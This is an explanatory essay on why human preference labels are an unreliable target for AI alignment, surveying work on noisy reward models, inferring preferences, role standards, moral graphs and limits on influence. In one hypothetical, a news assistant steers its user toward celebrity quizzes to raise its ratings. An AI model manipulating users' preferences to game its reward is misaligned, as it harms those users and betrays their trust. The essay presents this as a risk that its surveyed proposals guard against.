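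Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that people chose. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. Wu concludes that the standard check can't detect bad labels. The warning is fair, but the small drop is also reassuring, because random errors shrink the gaps between replies' scores without changing most of the order.

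The rankings of closely matched responses did change, however. Reversing 10% of the labels changed which response the small reward model ranked higher in 11% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by less than one point, almost as many rankings must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The model's rankings of those pairs depended on chance differences in the data.

Errors concentrated on close calls did much more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact. Wu thinks errors on close calls are more realistic, because AI judges were more likely to accept a swap when their preference was weak. But reversing every close call is more like having annotators who consistently prefer the worse reply. Annotators with no preference would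 choose it only about half the time.

Wu also generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best reply to each prompt. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed made picks that were no better than random, as expected, since those labels contain no information. But the scores it gave its picks still rose as the number of replies to choose from increased, so a developer looking only at those scores would have thought the replies were improving. This reward model had also learned to rank replies partly by length.

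### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

The experiments so far try to separate preferences from errors by looking for contradictions. But some errors are perfectly consistent, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never reveal them. They think of behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is a reward function, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner, the process that leads from what she wants to what she does, including any mistakes:

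**planner(reward function) = behaviour**

Suppose an annotator called Gita always clicks on the longer reply. We could explain this in several ways:

1. She wants long replies and picks what she wants.
2. She doesn't care which reply wins and clicks on the longer one out of habit.
3. She wants short replies and always picks the opposite of what she wants.
4. She wants accurate replies and mistakes length for accuracy.

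All four explanations predict the same clicks, so no number of further comparisons could rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

We can't choose between these explanations by taking the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit the data equally well. The third explanation is almost as simple as the first, because it only reverses both what Gita wants and how she acts on it. The second is simple too, because it consists only of her behaviour. The fourth, perhaps the most believable, is more complicated because it has to specify exactly how she goes wrong.

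The third explanation is implausible. It is harder to choose between the first and the fourth, and the choice matters because the company should train its model to write longer replies if the first is true and more accurate ones if the fourth is. Joe, the cafeteria customer, presents the same problem, since his choices alone can't show whether the display misleads him or he just likes what is easy to reach.

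If the company asked Gita, she might say that she cares only about accuracy. But her answer is also behaviour, and it supports the fourth explanation only if we assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as acting reasonably and can't come from observation alone. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share many such assumptions. Their result doesn't rule out knowing people's preferences, but it does mean that anyone who infers them from clicks has assumed something about how people make mistakes.

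The Bradley-Terry formula includes an assumption of this kind, that people usually choose the reply they prefer and make more mistakes when they prefer it only slightly. If most annotators are like Gita, a reward model trained with the formula will give long replies high scores, whether the annotators wanted length or were fooled by it.

### Better noise models and more data

Many researchers would reply that these are ordinary statistical problems. If a company knows that 30% of answers to a question are random, it can undo their effect:

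**(0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.90**

It can also estimate a separate error rate for each annotator and each kind of question, and give less weight to unreliable answers. Wu cites several training methods designed to withstand wrong labels, and earlier tests in which reward models still worked when up to 30% or 40% of the labels were randomly reversed.

PluriHarms provides some evidence for this view. Given 100 of a person's ratings, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. If people had answered at random, their earlier ratings would not have helped. An error of 20 points is still large, and the improvement may come partly from learning that some people use higher numbers than others, but the ratings clearly reflect something stable about each person.

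This defence is strongest when people have preferences and sometimes fail to report them. A company with enough data and a good estimate of the error rate can then recover what they prefer. A noise model can also treat someone who picks A three times out of four as having a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable. They object that the model would treat that person the same way even if they had no preference or were responding to the wording.

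Even with a million single answers, the company would know very precisely that 78% choose A, but not which of the three groups it had. To find out, it needs to ask annotators some questions twice. Ghafouri and his co-authors calculate that showing annotators 5% of their items a second time would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend an "unsure" button, so that people who have no preference can say so.

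An annotator who gives the same answer each time a question is repeated may still understand it differently from how the company intended. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and both would pass any test of consistency. To discover this, the company would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions about what people want and the mistakes they make, combined with enough data, could determine the rest. If so, the defenders of better noise models may be right about how to estimate preferences once those assumptions are made, but they can't justify the assumptions by collecting more clicks. To train on Gita's labels, the company has to decide whether her liking for long replies is a preference to satisfy or an error to correct.

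## Proposals for what an AI agent should pursue instead of stated preferences

The company could not learn from more clicks whether to satisfy or correct Gita's liking for long replies. Some researchers conclude that developers should give AI systems something other than preferences to pursue. The choice of what to pursue matters most for AI agents, which act on people's behalf as well as answering them.

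In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) oppose an approach they call *preferentist*. On this view, people act more or less as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a rational agent maximises expected utility. An AI system should therefore satisfy the preferences of the person it serves, or their combined preferences if it serves many people.

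In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% never defined values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. But they built their sample from papers that cite four influential works, three of which describe training models on human feedback, so many papers in the sample were bound to use that method too. Pairs of readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

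OpenAI's researchers made a more modest claim in their 2022 paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback. They wrote, in a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, that the model followed the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not human values in any broader sense. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends that anyone whose work relies only on preferences limit their claims in the same way.

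### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan et al. propose that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, much as we expect an accountant to follow the standards of accountancy regardless of what a client wants. Everyone with a stake in the system would help negotiate these standards.

They argue that preference labels are closer to judgements about a role than to preferences. Annotators usually judge something specific, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. They can do this without ranking the replies all things considered, just as a dog show judge can pick the best spaniel without wanting to own one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) interprets the labels the same way, and adds that they don't update as people and society change.

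This would help in Gita's case. If the people affected have agreed that an assistant should be accurate, the company can treat her preference for longer replies as an error whenever it leads her to choose a less accurate one, without needing to know what she really wants.

But the people who negotiate the standards may not have settled views either. Parents and teachers may never have considered whether a homework assistant should give the answer to a pupil who is about to give up. They would have to work out a view during the negotiation, and whoever ran the meeting could influence that view, as in a deliberative poll. They would at least have time to discuss a few general questions, whereas annotators make many quick decisions alone.

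An agreement can also reflect who had the most power in the negotiation. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) argues that a group's norms should take account of the people who suffer from them, and that aligning everyone's wishes may not be enough to correct unequal power. It calls for specific protections for people the group has recognised as vulnerable. But somebody has to decide who counts as vulnerable, and an unfair negotiation can't settle that fairly.

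*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* suggests that AI agents follow a universal minimum set of standards, local norms within it, and personal settings within those norms. A user could then choose a blunt tone but could not switch off a protection for other people. This reduces how much people have to agree on, though they still have to agree on where each layer ends.

### Values that carry their reasons

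A preference ranking can show that someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, but the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should also have a record of people's reasons for their preferences.

Developers already give models principles in ordinary language, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Edelman and colleagues think plain text is too imprecise. Suppose a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful could give her the answers so that she passes or refuse so that she learns, and the word "helpful" doesn't specify which.

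One proposal is for AI agents to use *thick models of value*, which are structured records of what people care about, why they care about it, and how their values relate to one another. For example, an agent helping a user with healthy living might work out from such a record that she wants to enjoy being active, and would not just try to improve her test results.

The most developed example comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* All three also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*. Their method runs as follows:

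1. A chatbot shows the participant a question that someone might ask an AI model. In one case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. The chatbot interviews the participant about what matters in a good reply and summarises the answer on a *values card*. A value here is a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. When you choose a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, it has to be open, but only your wish for somewhere intimate counts as a value.
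3. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation.
4. The researchers combine these comparisons into a *moral graph*, which shows which values people tend to consider wisest in each situation.

A trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans used three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top.

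Participants also said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. This is a good result for people who had not yet formulated their values, but it means the chatbot helped form the values it wrote on the cards and didn't just record what people already thought.

The definition of a value also affects what goes on the cards. Some participants initially wanted the model to tell the girl not to have an abortion because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they focused on criteria such as whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more experience of life. A believer might object that the card leaves out their original view, since someone who thinks abortion is permissible could accept the new criterion too. Most participants evidently didn't feel misrepresented, but people can feel well represented by a card that omits what they disagree with others about.

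Like written principles, the cards are text that a model has to interpret. Written principles can also give reasons, so a moral graph may differ less from a carefully written document than Edelman and colleagues suggest. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on a moral graph to future work.

Smart and colleagues suggest starting from anthropology instead. They quote the anthropologist David Graeber, who described value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. On this view, people's values take their meaning from a particular culture and situation. A researcher studying what the marsh meant to its neighbours might therefore spend a year watching how they farm, fish and argue about it. The evidence would not depend on the wording of a survey. But it would not show how many herons are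 worth one house, and it could record an injustice as a local value. For example, an anthropologist at Jayamma's brick kiln would have found that the workers accepted lower pay for women.

Smart and colleagues do not say how to turn such research into instructions for an AI agent. Their most practical suggestion is that researchers read the preference datasets they use, because many of the conversations in them are mostly nonsense and annotators often have to choose the less absurd of two replies.

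### A conversation that becomes the reward

A developer could help each user work out their own values and train the agent to follow them, rather than seek one set of values for everyone. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with 30 people from the University of Waterloo.

In the main study, 21 participants watched a simulated farm worker collect apples and rubbish on a small grid that it shared with three others. Each participant judged whether the worker behaved respectfully in a few examples and explained why. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The participant replied and could start again if her idea of respect had changed. Finally, she explained her view of the example that was hardest for the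 model to judge.

The language model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples, which made it that participant's personal reward model. Nine other people did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to choose whom to harm. The researchers compared the results with a version that left out the reflective part of the conversation, and with conventional models trained on labels alone. These figures show how often each one matched the participants' own labels:

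| | Respectful farming | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Same method without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Model trained on 30 labels from that person | 59% | 79% |
| Model trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50% in either study. Reflection improved the results in both, although the evidence from nine people is weak. It helped most with the farm, where people meant different things by "respectful". One participant cared only about whether the worker stayed in its own area, while three others each used seven features. Pooling everyone's labels for the farm produced a model no better than chance. People agreed more about the car, where ordinary labels did better than the conversation.

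The system used GPT-3.5, and today's much stronger models might do better. A more serious limitation is that participants labelled the examples just after the conversation. At least five people in the farm study reconsidered their idea of respect because of the system's suggestions, so the labels may have matched the conversation partly because it had changed what people thought. Blair and colleagues did not repeat the labelling a week later to check whether the new views lasted.

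Even if they did last, another system might have suggested other features and left people with a different idea of respect. This approach doesn't require users to have a settled view already, but it gives the system the influence that a facilitator has in group discussions. These conversations averaged less than 20 minutes, whereas people may use a personal assistant every day for years.

### A user who becomes easier to please

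Suppose that Rosa has a news assistant and rates its work from 1 to 10 each day. She asks for summaries of council meetings, which are hard to do well. The assistant could keep trying, or it could slip in some celebrity quizzes until she starts asking for those instead:

| | First 10 days | Next 90 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep summarising council meetings | 6 a day | 6 a day | 600 |
| Steer Rosa towards quizzes | 5 a day | 9 a day | 860 |

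An assistant that maximises its total rating will choose the quizzes. All of Rosa's ratings are sincere, and nobody has lied to her. The assistant scores better because it has changed what she wants into something it can easily provide.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this incentive arises whenever a system adds up its rewards across different tasks. They suggest giving the system preferences that are complete within each sequence of tasks but don't rank one sequence against another. Rosa's assistant would then try to write good summaries or good quizzes, whichever she wanted. The lack of ranking makes the assistant safer because it would have no reliable reason to move her from one to the other. The researchers admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The proposal also wouldn't stop the assistant from lowering Rosa's standards for summaries if its reward for that task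 were still her rating.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that a system people use often can't avoid shaping their preferences, so developers should set limits on how it does so. They would let it try to improve the user's well-being only within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence.* It should not set the user's immediate wants persistently against her goals, her sense of who she is, or her values.
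- *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back at the end, she should approve of what happened.
- *Bounded influence.* It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Rosa's assistant might satisfy several of these. By the end she likes quizzes, so she may look back with approval. If she no longer thinks of herself as someone who follows local politics, her wants and her sense of who she is are coherent again. The quizzes may be perfectly accurate. The limit on influence therefore has to do much of the work:

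**influence = distance between what she would come to want with this assistant and what she would come to want with a reference system**

Suppose we measure Rosa's preferences by the share of her reading time she wants to spend on quizzes. This would reach 80% with the assistant but only 20% with an ordinary search engine. The difference of 60 percentage points would exceed a limit of 15. But if the reference system were a rival app that would have brought her to 75%, the difference would be only 5 points, and the assistant would pass.

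The limit would also stop an excellent teacher who turned a bored pupil into a keen musician, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They accept that the constraints and the reference system are moral choices, and that a strict limit could protect a user's existing addiction or prejudice.

They also describe a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the user might come to have. This rules out the quizzes, which are worse than doing nothing by Rosa's original standards. But the rule would also block so many worthwhile changes that the system might end up doing very little, since doing nothing is always allowed.

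### When the standards run out

Even when people have agreed on an AI agent's role and nobody is manipulating anyone, the agent may face two options that its standards don't rank. Wang (2026) makes this objection to Zhi-Xuan's proposal in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, using the example of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but the longer journeys can damage the organs. Experts might agree on every fact, and agree that fairness and saving lives both matter, without thinking that any exact weighting of the two is correct.

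Most agents would not notice that a choice is hard, because they combine their aims into a single score, which makes each option better than, worse than or equal to any other. Wang suggests giving the agent several scoring rules, each with a different but reasonable set of weights. If the rules rank the options differently, the agent should treat the choice as hard.

Wang's everyday example is a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 out of 10 for cost and 5 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 5 and 9:

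| Weight on architecture | Lisbon | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 5) = 7.1 | (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 9) = 6.2 |
| 0.6 | (0.4 × 8) + (0.6 × 5) = 6.2 | (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 9) = 7.4 |

The rules disagree, and they still disagree if a cheaper flight raises Lisbon's cost score to 8.5, an improvement that would have broken a tie. But someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the highest reasonable weight on architecture were 0.4, both rules would choose Lisbon and the agent would detect no difficulty. Wang proposes this as an idea for engineers to explore and has not tested it.

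An agent that recognises a hard choice could ask the user, hand the decision over, keep the options open, or pick at random. Suppose the man who visits his mother every Sunday has an agent that handles his job applications, and the distant company makes an offer. The agent could ask how much the visits matter to him, but he has never worked that out, and the way it asks might shape his answer. Edelman and colleagues say that requests for clarification only defer the problem unless the system has some idea of what would count as a good answer.

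The agent would do better here to hand the decision to the man, because only he can commit himself to one life or the other. The agent could also ask the company for another month, or for a trial period with Sundays free. But the company may hire someone else in the meantime, and waiting would then amount to turning the job down.

None of this helps a self-driving car, which can't stop to consult its passenger about how to share risk with a cyclist. A random choice is quick and may be fair, but it seems better suited to choosing a holiday than to a decision as serious as the man's, where it seems wrong. Wang also considers agents that settle hard choices by revising their own aims, as people sometimes do. No existing system can do this the way people can, and Wang warns that a system that could might adopt aims we don't share.

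### The case for preference data

Wang criticises preference data but expects it to remain important, partly because there is so much of it. It is also quick to collect. An annotator could compare many replies in the 16 minutes or so that Blair's participants spent, on average, discussing what respect meant on one small farm.

Preference data also gives ordinary people a say. Annotators don't have to justify their choices, and a company can count each annotator's choices equally. Wang worries that alternatives to preference data would depend more on experts and be less democratic. This is a good reason to ask the public, but it supports current practice only if the annotators resemble the people the model will affect. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read, 91% did not specify whose values the research was meant to follow.

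The defence is strongest where people can easily tell which option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people in these situations usually know how to trade price against quality or time against comfort. In Blair's self-driving study, where people mostly agreed, 30 plain labels predicted a person's judgements better than a conversation did.

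A defender can add that every alternative also depends on someone's judgement, because someone has to choose who negotiates the standards, what counts as a value, or how much influence is too much. Counting clicks requires judgement as well, though it may seem more honest. As Gita's case showed, a company that uses clicks has to choose the annotators, the questions and a theory of how people make mistakes. It can make these choices without announcing them, whereas Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence is a number that outsiders could dispute if the company published it.

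Developers could also keep collecting clicks but ask a different question. Edelman and colleagues suggest that people or AI models could use the winning values from a moral graph to choose between replies. If a company asked Gita which reply was more accurate, she might still click on the longer one. But the company could check some of her answers against the facts, which it can't do when it asks only which reply she prefers.
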